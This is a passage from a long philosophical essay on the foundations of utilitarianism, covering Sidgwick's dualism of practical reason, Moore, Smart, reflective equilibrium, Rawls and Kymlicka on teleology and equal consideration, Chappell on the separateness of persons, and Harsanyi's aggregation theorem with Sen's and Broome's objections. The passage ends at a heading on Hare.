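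Sidgwick came to believe both that it is irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness and that one ought to promote the happiness of all, a conflict he called the dualism of practical reason. Skelton, in *Sidgwick's Ethics*, describes it as the thesis that utilitarianism and egoism are "coordinate but conflicting requirements of rationality". The dualism damages Sidgwick's case in two ways. He held that self-evident propositions cannot contradict one another, so either one of these two isn't self-evident or his test for self-evidence is unreliable. And when duty and self-interest conflict, a person has no rational way to choose between them.

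The conflict would disappear if God or the universe guaranteed that doing right was always in one's own interest. Sidgwick did not think he could prove this. He ended the first edition of *Methods of Ethics* by saying that the attempt to frame a perfect ideal of rational conduct was "foredoomed to inevitable failure". He cut most of that paragraph in 1877 after critics objected. He ended the final version more cautiously, comparing the assumption that duty and interest agree with assumptions in science that we accept because our beliefs would not be coherent without them.

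In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore calls Sidgwick's view that egoism is rational an "absurd conclusion". He argues that nothing can be good only for me. My happiness belongs to me, but if it is good, it is simply good that it exists, and everyone has as much reason to promote it as I have. C. D. Broad pointed out that an egoist can admit that other people's happiness is just as valuable as his own and still claim that each person has a special obligation to produce good in himself. That view may be unattractive, but it isn't contradictory.

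In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer tried to resolve Sidgwick's conflict between egoism and benevolence. They propose that an intuition is most reliable when careful reflection leaves a person convinced of it, other careful thinkers independently agree, and its appeal has no plausible explanation unrelated to its truth. Egoism fails the last condition, because natural selection favours creatures that look after themselves and their relatives, so we would find egoism compelling even if it were false. Equal concern for distant strangers doesn't help anyone leave more descendants. They therefore think that we grasp benevolence through a general capacity to reason, much as we grasp higher mathematics, which was no use to our ancestors either.

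Guy Kahane, in "Evolution and Impartiality" (2014), replied that this argument discredits too much. Natural selection also explains why we think pain is bad, since animals that didn't mind injury would have been less likely to survive. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit egoism, it should also discredit the belief that suffering is bad, leaving utilitarians with no account of what is good or bad for others. If the belief about suffering is still justified because it is so plausible in its own right, egoists can defend their view in the same way.

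A utilitarian might answer that we know pain is bad by feeling it, and need no intuition. That seems right, but feeling pain shows me only that my own pain is bad, and the egoist has never denied that his own pain is bad. To conclude that everyone's pain is bad, the utilitarian must rely on benevolence alone. The evolutionary argument may still make egoism look less secure than Sidgwick supposed, but I doubt it could move many egoists who weren't already wavering.

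### Moore on the meaning of "right"

Moore wanted to promote the good, but he didn't think the good was happiness. Quinton (1973), in *Utilitarian Ethics*, declines to call him a utilitarian because Moore gave the highest value to affection between people and the contemplation of beauty. Moore was still a consequentialist, and in *Principia Ethica* he made consequentialism true by definition. According to Moore, saying that I am morally bound to do something just means that it will produce "the greatest possible amount of good in the Universe".

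If this were correct, consequentialism would need no proof. Asking whether one ought to do what has the best results would be like asking whether bachelors are unmarried. Ross, who held that we have an independent duty to keep promises, would be contradicting himself.

But the same book contains an argument against definitions of this kind, the open-question argument. If "good" meant "pleasant", then "This is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as pointless a question as "This is pleasant, but is it pleasant?" It isn't pointless, since people argue about it and understand one another. Moore concluded that "good" doesn't mean "pleasant", and that any other definition of "good" would fail the same test. The test also applies to "right". The third person can say, "Policy B will produce the most good, but is it right?" She may be wrong to doubt it, but she hasn't misunderstood the word. Bertrand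 Russell objected to Moore's definition soon after the book came out, and Ross later used the point about "good" and "pleasant" against it.

Many philosophers now think that the open-question argument shows less than Moore hoped. Before chemists discovered that water is H₂O, people could sensibly ask whether it was, yet it was H₂O all along. Likewise, being right might be the same property as having the best results, even though the words differ in meaning. But chemists had evidence that water is H₂O. A consequentialist who argues this way also needs evidence for her claim, and a definition can't provide it.

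Moore gave up the definition in *Ethics* (1912) and treated "right" and "productive of the best results" as different ideas that always apply to the same acts. He found it self-evident that knowingly making the world worse than one could have made it must be wrong. His view now rested on an axiom, as Sidgwick's did, so it is subject to Sidgwick's rule that we should trust an apparent axiom less when other competent judges reject it. Ross, as careful a thinker as Moore, found it self-evident that promises bind us in their own right.

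### Smart's appeal to benevolence

Smart did not appeal to axioms, because he thought that ultimate moral principles express attitudes and do not state facts. Quinton describes such utilitarians as treating the principle as "a basic moral choice or commitment" that they recommend to others. In "An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics" (1973), Smart appeals to what he calls generalised benevolence, a disposition to seek happiness, or good results in some sense, for all human beings or perhaps all sentient beings. He hopes that his readers share it, and he tries to show them what follows if they do and to clear away confusions that might stop them from acting on it.

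Smart's appeal to a sentiment of benevolence avoids several of Mill's and Sidgwick's difficulties. He doesn't need to derive values from desires or show that the egoist is irrational. But he has nothing to say to a person without the sentiment, except that he doesn't share her attitude. He also has little to say to someone who has it alongside other sentiments. Most people care about strangers, but they also care about fairness and keeping their word, and Smart needs a reason why benevolence should take priority when these conflict.

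It is also unclear whether benevolence by itself leads to the greatest total. Someone who wishes all three people well will want the first to have 25 and the third to have 10, but she can't have both, and she can't choose between them by goodwill alone. Smart relies here on a comparison like Sidgwick's. It is rational for me to bear the pain of a dentist visit to avoid a worse toothache. Smart asks why it would not be rational to choose a similar pain for Jones if that is the only way to spare Robinson the toothache. One obvious answer is that Jones, unlike me, gets nothing in return for his pain.

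Smart admitted that utilitarianism has consequences that clash with ordinary moral feeling, but he was inclined to count this against the feeling rather than the theory. He was suspicious of testing general principles against reactions to particular cases. Most moral philosophers today use that method.

### Weighing principles against cases

John Rawls named this practice reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her considered judgements about cases and the general principles she finds plausible, then adjusts each in light of the other until they fit together. Neither automatically takes priority. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers anything else relevant, such as theories about what persons are or evidence about where her judgements come from. The dispute about evolution and egoism belongs to this wider process.

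Suppose she finds the utilitarian criterion plausible, but also thinks it wrong to take the unwilling owner's boat for a net gain of 1 unit. She could drop the criterion, or she could drop the judgement, perhaps because she decides that it reflects a useful habit of respecting property which has no force in this case. She could also move to rule consequentialism, which keeps the judgement and much of what attracted her to the criterion. Which she should do depends on how confident she is of each belief and what else she would have to change. There is no formula for this, and reasonable people will reach different conclusions.

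In "Sidgwick and Reflective Equilibrium" (1974), Singer objected to the method. He argued that our judgements about cases may come from discarded religions, from the customs of our class or from habits that once helped our ancestors to survive, so we have no reason to expect a true theory to match them. He also complained that if a theory is valid because it fits a person's judgements, it may be valid for one person and not for another. The second complaint is weaker than the first, because a defender can say that fit is only evidence of truth, and people with different evidence often reach different conclusions. The first complaint does count against many judgements, but Singer cannot reject them all, because someone has to judge the benevolence axiom convincing too.

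If a person accepts a principle on these grounds, it is not self-standing, at least for her, because her confidence in it depends partly on her other convictions. It may still be bedrock in the explanatory sense. Astronomers accepted Newton's account of gravity because it fitted the motions of the planets, and gravity also explained those motions. Likewise, someone may come to believe that only well-being matters because this fits her judgements about promises and theft, and still hold that facts about well-being explain why breaking promises and stealing are usually wrong.

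She can then find out whether the principle is comprehensive by going through the cases, including the awkward ones about character and blame. But the principle's agreement with her judgements about acts can't show that well-being is the foundation of morality, since a rule consequentialist and a contractualist may both accept all of those judgements. To choose between their explanations, she has to ask whether she finds it more believable that theft is wrong because a rule against it does the most good, or because the owner could reasonably reject rules that allow it.

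## Is total well-being the aim, or the by-product of treating people equally?

Sidgwick arrived at the aim of maximizing total well-being by treating the well-being of many people as he would treat one person's well-being at different times. John Rawls thought that utilitarians went wrong at this step. Other philosophers have since argued about whether a utilitarian has to take it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971), Rawls (1999) classifies moral theories by how they connect the good and the right. A teleological theory defines the good independently of the right, and then defines the right as whatever maximises the good. Classical utilitarianism is teleological because people can tell which of two pleasures is greater without asking whether anyone ought to have it, and the right act is then the one that produces the most pleasure. Rawls admits that such theories are deeply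 appealing, because it is natural to think that being rational means maximising something.

For Rawls, any theory that isn't teleological is deontological. It may define the good partly in terms of what is right, or it may deny that the right is what maximises the good. This makes his category wider than deontology in the usual sense. Someone who thinks that equality is good in itself, and that we should produce as much good as possible, is a consequentialist. But Rawls would not call her view teleological in the classical sense, because he thinks that questions about who gets what already belong to the right. Deontological theories in his sense still take consequences into account, and he says that a theory which did not would be "irrational, crazy".

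His own theory, outlined in the book's opening chapter, *Justice as Fairness*, is deontological. Its principles are those people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and they protect equal basic liberties whether or not this maximises anything. They also limit which satisfactions have any value. Suppose that 7 of the first person's 25 units under policy B come from his pleasure in seeing the third person kept in a lower position. A utilitarian counts these 7 units like any others, though she may worry about what such pleasures lead to. Rawls gives them no weight, because the first person could enjoy them only if someone else were treated unjustly. Removing them reduces B's total from 36 to 29, so even someone who adds up the units would now prefer policy A, which has 30. Rawls calls this limit on what counts as good the priority of the right over the good.

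### One person's choice applied to everyone

According to Rawls, the most natural way to become a utilitarian is to ask why a society should not balance its members' gains and losses as one person balances her own. The utilitarian imagines an impartial spectator who feels everybody's desires as if they were his own, arranges them into one system and satisfies as much of it as he can. In this procedure "many persons are fused into one", and Rawls concludes that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons." He thinks the right principle for anything depends on the nature of that thing. A society consists of distinct people with ends of their own, so we shouldn't expect a rule for one life to suit it.

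If the charge is a criticism of how people arrive at utilitarianism, it affects only those who arrive by that route. Rawls himself says there are other routes, and even allows that an agreement between separate people might lead to some form of the principle of utility. *Separateness of Persons*, an online essay that Richard Yetter Chappell co-wrote, therefore also considers the charge as an objection to the trade-offs themselves. In Robert Nozick's version, someone whom others use for their own benefit "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". When the third person gives up 7 units so that the first can gain 15, she gets nothing in return.

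Utilitarians reply that the person who gains is also a separate individual with only one life. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor already accepts imposing a cost on one person to benefit another. David Brink points out that Rawls's own principles often require such sacrifices of the wealthy. So imposing a loss without compensation can't always be wrong. The third person can accept this and still object, because she is the worst off of the three under policy B and loses so that the best off can have more, which is the reverse of the tax.

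### Kymlicka's two utilitarianisms

The Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka agreed with Rawls that utilitarianism has serious faults but denied that a teleological structure explains them. In "Rawls on Teleology and Deontology" (1988), he argued that there are two versions of utilitarianism, one that starts from the goal of maximizing total well-being and one that starts from treating people equally, and that both arrive at the same criterion.

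The equality-based version starts from the idea that every person matters equally. Its supporters say that to treat people as equals, we must give the same weight to each person's interests, whatever those interests are and whoever has them. Acting on this principle produces the greatest total well-being, but only "as a by-product". Kymlicka finds this reasoning in Bentham and in later utilitarians such as John Harsanyi and James Griffin.

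The goal-based version begins with a duty to bring about valuable states of affairs, and holds that the most valuable state is the one with the most well-being. Its supporters also count everyone's interests equally, but only because a unit of well-being adds the same value whoever has it. On this view, people matter as the places where well-being occurs, and Sen and Williams compare them to petrol tanks.

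In *Filosofía política y contemporánea*, the Spanish edition of his textbook *Contemporary Political Philosophy* (1990), Kymlicka divides utilitarianism into an account of well-being and an instruction to maximise it while giving equal weight to each person's. He describes two kinds of utilitarian, who disagree about whether equal weight is the reason to maximise well-being or follows from the aim of maximising it.

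Kymlicka thinks the goal-based version is hardly a moral theory. He asks to whom we would owe a duty to maximise well-being. We can't owe it to a state of affairs, because states of affairs have no claims on anyone. We might owe it to the people who would benefit, but then the most plausible duty is to give them equal consideration, which is the equality-based version. If we owe it to nobody, he thinks maximising well-being is more like an aesthetic ideal than a moral one.

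He supports this with a case in which three people could either live at 10 units of well-being each or have three children, with all six living at 6 units each. The larger population has the greater total, 36 against 30, so a goal-based utilitarian should prefer it even though the original three end up worse off. An equality-based utilitarian need not prefer it, because people who are never born have no claim to be born, and so keeping the population at three treats nobody unfairly.

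This case shows that the two versions give the same verdicts only while the number of people stays fixed. It is less clear that the case settles which of them is a moral theory. Kymlicka's question depends on the assumption that we owe every moral duty to somebody, which a goal-based utilitarian can reject. Most people think it would be wrong to conceive a child who would live briefly and in agony, even though, if we refrain, there is never anyone to whom we owed that duty.

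The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin had already drawn a similar distinction. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he sorted political theories by whether they take as basic a goal, such as the general welfare; a right, such as everyone's right to the greatest possible liberty; or a duty, such as obeying the Ten Commandments. In "What Is Equality?" (1981), he distinguished utilitarianism as an account of how to treat people as equals from utilitarianism as the pursuit of total well-being as something valuable.

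Someone who takes the equality-based view has to defend adding up well-being as the best way of treating people as equals. Kymlicka doesn't think it is. He objects, for instance, that it gives weight to a racist's wish that others have less.

### Is the equality-based version deontological?

Samuel Freeman replied in "Utilitarianism, Deontology, and the Priority of Right" (1994) that Kymlicka had confused two distinctions. Whether a theory is teleological depends on what its principle requires people to do. A principle that requires maximising well-being is teleological whatever the reason for accepting it, and counting equal interests equally is just part of working out which act maximises well-being. Freeman treats the priority of the right as a separate matter. According to *The Priority of the Right Over the Good* (2010), he takes it to be a claim about "the desires and interests moral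 agents can take into account". Rawls applies it when he refuses to count the first person's 7 units.

Seleme (2004), in *¿Puede el utilitarismo ser deontológico?* ("Can utilitarianism be deontological?"), makes a more detailed case against Kymlicka. He says that a theory can give priority to the right either in the argument for its principle or in the principle itself, and that Kymlicka's version does neither. He fills in the argument like this:

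1. People have a right to be treated as equally important.
2. Treating them in this way means giving equal consideration to the good of each.
3. Each person's good consists in his or her well-being.
4. So everyone's well-being should get equal weight.
5. So the right acts are those that maximise total well-being.

Kymlicka thinks the argument is deontological because it begins with a right to equal treatment. Seleme answers that the third step brings in a notion of the good that does not depend on that right. Following Scanlon, he takes well-being to be what a person has reason to want for herself, leaving aside other people and any obligations. The right to equal treatment explains why everyone's good counts equally, but it doesn't explain why pleasure in someone else's humiliation should count as part of anyone's good.

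To test the principle, Seleme imagines a dictator who cares only about power and adopts a policy that happens to maximise well-being. An ordinary utilitarian says that he acted rightly. Kymlicka's utilitarian might say that he acted wrongly because he did not consider everyone's interests equally, but then her criterion requires more than the greatest total and is no longer utilitarian. If she says that he acted rightly, her criterion is simply to maximise well-being, and the theory is teleological after all.

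Kymlicka's utilitarian should call the policy right and condemn the dictator's motives. She can't call her view "deontological" in Rawls's sense, but she keeps most of what Kymlicka wanted. In Kagan's terms, equal consideration is her foundational device and the goodness of results is her only factor. She does not imagine many people as one person, so Rawls's account of how utilitarians go wrong does not apply to her.

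Seleme suspects that Kymlicka confused a person's reasons for adopting a doctrine with what justifies it. That complaint would be fair if equal consideration were only what attracted someone to utilitarianism. But if equal consideration supports the utilitarian criterion, it is a foundation in the explanatory sense, whatever the criterion's content. That support is doubtful, because equal consideration might lead to the priority view instead.

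### A utilitarian who rejects consequentialism

An equality-based utilitarian may still believe that right acts always have the best outcomes, provided she denies that this makes them right. Eyal (2014), in *Non-Consequentialist Utilitarianism*, describes a sharper break with consequentialism. The utilitarian and consequentialist criteria are equivalent only if nothing but well-being makes outcomes good, and a person can accept the utilitarian criterion without believing that.

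In Eyal's example, a judge must decide whether to punish an evil assassin who is now quadriplegic and can't kill again. Most people believe the assassin is innocent, so punishing her would neither deter other killers nor console anyone. The judge thinks it is good in itself for the guilty to get what they deserve. Suppose punishment would reduce the assassin's well-being by 10 units and the judge values the gain in justice at 15. The judge then believes that punishment would have the better outcome, but she frees the assassin because she thinks, perhaps out of compassion, that one should always maximise well-being.

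The judge accepts the utilitarian criterion while rejecting both consequentialism and welfarism. Sen's three claims together lead to the criterion, but one can accept it without accepting all three. Eyal lists several reasons to accept it that don't appeal to good outcomes. Someone might think that a hypothetical contract binds us to maximise happiness, that we owe everyone equal concern, that a compassionate person would maximise happiness, or just that the criterion gives the right answer in enough cases.

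Sen, Kagan and Derek Parfit, among others, would deny that the judge is a utilitarian, because they include consequentialism in the definition of utilitarianism. Eyal answers that Hutcheson, Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all stated their principle in terms of happiness, without adding that happiness makes outcomes better. What is good for one person isn't automatically a good outcome, since it may be better for me if many others suffer in my place. He concedes that these writers may still have been consequentialists, and quotes a passage from Mill that points that way. But he thinks a definition shouldn't settle in advance how to read them, or why their principle is true.

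Other philosophers loosen the definition of consequentialism to cover any theory that tells us to maximise some kind of consequence, good or not. The judge is then a consequentialist, since the amount of well-being is one kind of consequence. Eyal replies that even these philosophers soon go back to talking about good consequences. Jonathan Dancy, for example, defines consequentialism by the difference an act makes to the world, but then explains it by asking whether the world is a better place.

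Many readers will find the judge's position odd, because she thinks justice is good but doesn't let it affect what she does. Eyal points out that Frances Kamm already holds that some benefits give us no reason to act in certain situations. He adds that the judge could admit that justice gives her some reason to punish, but not enough. This makes her consistent, which is all he sets out to show. She would still have to explain why she should always choose a good she values at 10 over one she values at 15. Compassion might explain it, since she can feel it for the assassin but not for justice. But then her case depends entirely on the criterion's foundation.

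Eyal also thinks that Kymlicka uses his terms inconsistently. Kymlicka seems to assume that for consequentialists an act is right *because* it has the best outcome. There is a good reason to include "because". Suppose acts are right because they are virtuous, and God secretly rewards each one by improving the whole world. Right acts would then always have the best outcomes, but this wouldn't be why they were right. But if we add "because" to the definition of consequentialism, we should add it to that of utilitarianism too. On Kymlicka's reading, Bentham thinks that acts are right because they treat people equally, so by the stricter definition he isn't a utilitarian of any kind. Without "because", he is a utilitarian whose theory rests on equality.

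### Persons as receptacles of value

Kymlicka complained that goal-based utilitarians see persons only as places where well-being occurs. Singer, himself a utilitarian, gave the best-known statement of this picture. He wrote that on one version of the theory, sentient beings are like receptacles, and it does not matter if one breaks so long as its contents can go into another.

In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell agrees that some utilitarians might think like this but argues that none of them has to. Suppose that Bob is in agony. One utilitarian wants to relieve his pain because she wants the world to contain less pain. Another wants to relieve it because it is bad for Bob. If both believed that a certain pain was good for Bob, only the first would still want to be rid of it for its own sake, an attitude Chappell finds perverse.

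The charge that utilitarians treat people as interchangeable is harder to answer. Chappell imagines Connie, who has two poison victims and enough antidote for one. She sees that total well-being will be the same whichever she saves, and feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Chappell thinks that Connie is making a deep moral mistake and ought to feel torn between the two people. Her mistake is to want only the greatest total, and to value each person's well-being merely as a contribution to it.

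A utilitarian can instead want each person's well-being for that person's sake, Bob's for Bob's and Sally's for Sally's. She still makes trade-offs but sees them as involving real losses. Investing $5 to earn $10 leaves you nothing to regret, but if one person loses 7 units of well-being so that another can gain 15, Chappell's utilitarian accepts the exchange and regrets it for the sake of the person who lost. *Separateness of Persons* compares her to an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others and still mourns the one she burned.

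Seth Lazar, quoted in Chappell's *Constitutive Instrumentality* (2018), objects that this distinguishes utilitarians from a straw man, since the total is just the well-being of individuals taken together, and anyone who values it for its own sake already values theirs. But a person can value a whole without valuing each part separately. Someone who cares about Joe need not mind which of his shins is hurt, and Connie could think of people in the same way, whether or not any utilitarian philosopher ever has.

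Another difficulty is that we cannot have a separate desire for the well-being of a person we have never heard of. Chappell answers that a general concern for strangers can stand in for the separate concerns we would have if we knew them. He admits that this is harder to say about people who may never exist.

In a later post, *Separate people have independent value*, Chappell claims that fully respecting the separateness of persons requires thinking that five deaths by torture are five times as bad as one. Critics think that adding up harms and benefits can give the wrong answer even when each person matters separately. Scanlon imagines a man, Jones, trapped in a television transmitter room, who will suffer an hour of severe pain unless the station interrupts a football match. It seems right to rescue him however many people are watching.

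Parfit showed that it is risky to generalise from such cases. Suppose we should always give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of others an extra minute each. If we made this choice once for each member of a community of just over a million people, everyone would gain a year. If we chose the minutes every time, everyone would gain about two years, because a year is about half a million minutes. A critic can still reply that the principle applies only to single choices. Parfit's argument also leaves room for giving extra weight to people who are badly off, which is how he would explain the case of Jones.

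Chappell's utilitarian doesn't fit either of Kymlicka's descriptions. She has a separate aim for each person's well-being and uses the total to weigh those aims against one another, so the total is neither her single aim nor the by-product of a fair procedure. This answers the charge that she values people only as receptacles for well-being. It doesn't answer the complaint of the third person, who still gets 3 units under policy B, even if the utilitarian regrets it. A supporter of the priority view can also want each person's well-being for that person's sake, and she may give the third person's loss enough extra weight to choose policy A.

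## Deriving utilitarianism from impartial choice

A utilitarian who starts from equal concern for everyone still has to show why this should lead to adding up well-being. The economist John Harsanyi gave two main arguments that the theory of rational choice under risk could supply this step. R. M. Hare tried to reach the same conclusion from the meaning of "ought", and Derek Parfit argued that the best version of Kant's ethics leads to rules with the best consequences.

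### An equal chance of being anyone

In an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, Harsanyi imagines a millionaire who prefers capitalism because under socialism he would probably be a badly paid minor official. Nobody would call this a moral judgement, but Harsanyi thinks it would become one if the man chose as though he had the same chance of occupying any position in either society. The man may know that he is a millionaire, but he has to try to disregard it.

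To work out what such a chooser would do, Harsanyi uses expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. On this theory, a rational person chooses as if she gave each possible outcome a number, its utility, multiplied each number by the probability of that outcome, and picked the option with the highest sum. In a society of *n* people, the chooser has a chance of 1/*n* of being each of them. If their utilities are *U*₁ to *U*ₙ, the society's expected utility for him is

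*W* = (1/*n*) × (*U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ)

which is the average utility of its members. Suppose for now that the units of well-being in policies A and B are utilities of this kind. Under A the chooser gets 10 whoever he turns out to be. Under B he has one chance in three of getting 25, one of getting 8 and one of getting 3, which is worth 12. He therefore chooses B, as a utilitarian would.

Average and total utility can still rank outcomes differently when the number of people changes. In Kymlicka's case of the three people who could have children, average utility is higher in the smaller population. Harsanyi thought the average gave far better results in such cases, while Hare preferred the total. So even if Harsanyi's argument succeeds, it doesn't quite establish that we should produce the greatest total utility.

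The chooser also has to compare how well off he would be as different people. Harsanyi says we do this by imagining ourselves with another person's tastes, education and circumstances, as a family does when it must decide who most needs the last nut at the end of a trip. We assume that people react similarly once we have allowed for such differences. Harsanyi admits that no observation could verify this assumption, but he points out that we also rely on it when we believe that other people are conscious.

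Broome raises a difficulty in a chapter of Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*. He would rather have the life and character of a philosopher than those of an economist, and he imagines that many economists would prefer the opposite. Each can take full account of the other's values and still disagree, because each compares the lives by their own. Two choosers could then assign different utilities to the same three lives and disagree about which policy has the higher average. Broome concludes that comparisons between people require a theory of what is good for them that doesn't come from their preferences.

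Harsanyi excludes sadistic, envious and malicious preferences because he thinks goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another. Excluding any pleasure the first person takes in the third person's low position could again tip the choice to A. But a chooser who might turn out to be the first person would enjoy that pleasure, so the equal-chance argument gives him no reason to ignore it. Harsanyi bases the exclusion on a moral idea about goodwill, much as Rawls bases it on the priority of the right.

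### Rawls's more cautious chooser

Harsanyi published his argument in 1953, and Rawls later developed a similar device independently. Rawls's choosers stand behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their class, talents and aims. He denies that they should treat every position as equally likely, because they have no basis for assigning probabilities. He also thinks they would care little about gains above a satisfactory minimum, and that some alternatives would have results nobody could accept. In these conditions he thinks it reasonable to follow the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst position is 10 under A and 3 under B, so Rawls's chooser picks A, regardless of the possibility of getting 25.

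This example simplifies Rawls's theory. His choosers select principles for the basic institutions of society, and they protect equal liberties and fair opportunities before they consider income. They also measure positions by what he calls primary goods, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, rather than by well-being.

Harsanyi thought maximin was a highly irrational rule. Suppose a third policy gave two people 100 each and the last person 9.9. A chooser following maximin would still take A, giving up a two-in-three chance of gaining 90 units to avoid losing a tenth of a unit. Rawls can reply that he recommends the rule only in the special conditions he describes, which don't hold here if 9.9 is a decent life. But then the choice between A and B also depends on whether 3 units is a life of servitude, which would make accepting B look reckless, or a comfortable life, which would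 make refusing it look timid.

Harsanyi also feared that absolute priority for the worst off would require redistribution so drastic that it might set off a civil war. Fleurbaey and colleagues answer that economists have often applied maximin to taxation without getting extreme results, because a government that wants to raise money for the poor has to preserve the incentives of the rich. They accept that other policies might produce extreme results.

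The third person might also complain that she never had one chance in three of being the first person, whereas someone who buys a losing lottery ticket did have a chance of winning. Harsanyi could reply that the imagined lottery is only a way of making his chooser impartial. That is a reasonable answer, but then the argument depends on an idea of fairness as well as one of rationality, since the millionaire who prefers capitalism for his own sake isn't irrational. Scanlon has a different idea of fairness, on which we consider people one at a time and ask what each could reasonably reject. If Harsanyi is right, utilitarianism is a derived criterion that rests on the claim that moral choice is rational choice by someone who might be anybody.

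### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's second argument, from 1955, doesn't involve an imaginary chooser. It is a mathematical theorem about how to rank prospects, which are options with uncertain results, such as leaving home without an umbrella. Harsanyi wrote in terms of people's preferences, but Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, follow Broome in restating it in terms of what is good for people. It has three premises:

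1. For each person, the ranking of prospects by how good they are for her satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The ranking of prospects by how good they are overall satisfies the same axioms.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The axioms require, for example, that any two prospects can be compared, and that mixing an equal chance of some third prospect into both never reverses their order. The last premise is a version of what economists call the Pareto principle. From these premises it follows that a prospect *p* is better overall than another prospect exactly when it has the higher value of

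*W*(*p*) = *a*₁*U*₁(*p*) + *a*₂*U*₂(*p*) + … + *a*ₙ*U*ₙ(*p*)

Here *U*₁(*p*) is the first person's expected utility from *p*, and so on, while *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are fixed positive weights. If we also assume that everyone counts equally, the weights are all the same, and the better prospect is the one with the greater sum of utilities.

None of the premises mentions addition, so it may seem surprising that a sum comes out of them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain it with an example. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries and neither thinks much of coconuts. Imagine a coin toss that gives both of them their favourite fruit if it lands heads and gives both of them coconuts if it lands tails. Now imagine another toss, which always gives one of them the favourite fruit and the other a coconut, and which settles only who gets which. Each of them has a 50 per cent chance of the favourite fruit in either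 case, so the two tosses are equally good for Ann and equally good for Bob. By the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. If we set the value of the outcome in which both get coconuts at 0, it follows that

½*W*(both favourites) = ½*W*(only Ann's) + ½*W*(only Bob's)

and so the value of giving both their favourites is the sum of the values of giving each of them theirs alone. When only Ann's fruit varies, the overall ranking has to follow hers, so the value of her part is simply her utility multiplied by a weight.

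People who care about equality will object to the step in which the two tosses count as equally good. The toss with matching results leaves Ann and Bob equal however the coin lands, while the other toss guarantees that one of them does worse than the other. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that anyone who thinks equality valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject the Pareto premise for prospects. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond attacked the premise about the overall ranking. Suppose Ann and Bob both want the only apple, and it would be equally good overall for either of them to have it. Under the axioms, tossing a coin for it is no better than handing it to Ann, but many people think the toss is better because it is fairer to Bob.

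Someone who accepts all the premises has a ranking of prospects but not yet a criterion of right action. To conclude that it is right to choose policy B, she also needs consequentialism, which Harsanyi's theorem neither assumes nor proves.

The theorem also leaves open whether utilitarianism rests on the premises. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest that it does when they write that the additive form "emerges from more basic principles", but a proof can give us reason to believe something without showing what makes it true. Someone who thinks total well-being is the foundation of morality can accept the theorem as new evidence for her view and still say that the Pareto principle holds because well-being is what matters.

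### Do these utilities measure well-being?

Sen objected in the 1970s that Harsanyi's theorems may have little to do with utilitarianism. The objection concerns what the utilities in the theorems measure, and John Weymark later stated it formally in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991).

Suppose you like bananas most and coconuts least. To find your utility for a strawberry, we look for a gamble between a banana and a coconut that you would find exactly as attractive as getting the strawberry for certain. If that gamble has an 80 per cent chance of the banana, and we set the banana at 1 and the coconut at 0, the strawberry gets 0.8. It gets this number whether you settled on the gamble because a strawberry is nearly as good for you as a banana or because you dislike taking risks.

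This affects the choice between the two policies. Suppose that the 10s, the 25, the 8 and the 3 measure well-being, and that each person's utility is the natural logarithm of her well-being, as it might be if people are cautious about risk. All of Harsanyi's premises can still be true, but the sum of utilities is higher under A, just as it was when the priority view used the logarithm. Harsanyi's equal-chance chooser would also pick A if he had this attitude to risk. Broome, in *General and Personal Good*, connects neutrality about risk with utilitarianism and avoidance of risk with the priority view. To get utilitarianism from the theorem, we have to add that a gamble is exactly as good for a person as getting its average well-being for certain. On that assumption, a 50–50 chance of doubling your well-being or losing it all is just as good for you as keeping what you have, which is hard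 to believe.

Harsanyi answered that attitudes to risk show how much things matter to people. If Mr X pays $5 for one chance in a thousand of winning $1,000, then winning must matter to him about a thousand times as much as losing $5, although the prize is only 200 times as large. Perhaps he badly needs a deposit for a car. Similarly, someone who risks his life to escape from a government that has barred him from university must care a lot about education. These examples convincingly show that strong desires are one cause of risk-taking, but Mr X may also enjoy gambling. Harsanyi didn't think there was a separate measure of well-being, and he dismissed Sen's distinction as a "camouflage operation" for people who were really utilitarians.

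Broome has a better reply, which is that Sen's objection assumes we already know how much better one life is than another, apart from any attitude to risk. Broome doubts this. We can often tell that one life is better than another, but he thinks we have to construct a measure of how much better. Suppose that it is just worthwhile for someone with a middling life to accept two chances of a poor life in return for one chance of a good one. We would naturally conclude that the gain is twice as large as the loss, much as we conclude that one object weighs as much as two others when they balance on scales. If we measure well-being in this way, people are neutral about risks to it by construction, and Sen's objection disappears.

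Greaves defends Harsanyi along similar lines with an example about parcels. Anyone can tell which of two cubic parcels is bigger by seeing which doorways they fit through. But we can't say whether one is twice as big as the other until we decide whether to compare their sides, faces or volumes. Greaves tentatively suggests that earlier utilitarians' talk about amounts of well-being was just as unclear. If so, Harsanyi made their theory more precise without changing the subject.

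The strength of this reply depends on one's theory of well-being. Someone who thinks well-being is pleasure might measure it in the smallest steps a person can notice, as the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed in 1881. This measure would be independent of risk, so Sen could ask why utilities should match it. The reply may therefore work less well for Bentham and Mill than for utilitarians who have no such measure.

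If, as this reply has it, the figures in the table come from attitudes to risk, the third person can't accept them and then complain that they ignore how cautious people are, because caution would already have widened the gap between 3 and 10 relative to the gap between 10 and 25. But she can still ask whether they are the right figures. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think that after Harsanyi the main question is what to add up rather than whether to add, whereas traditional utilitarians thought they already knew what to add up.

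### Hare and the logic of "ought"

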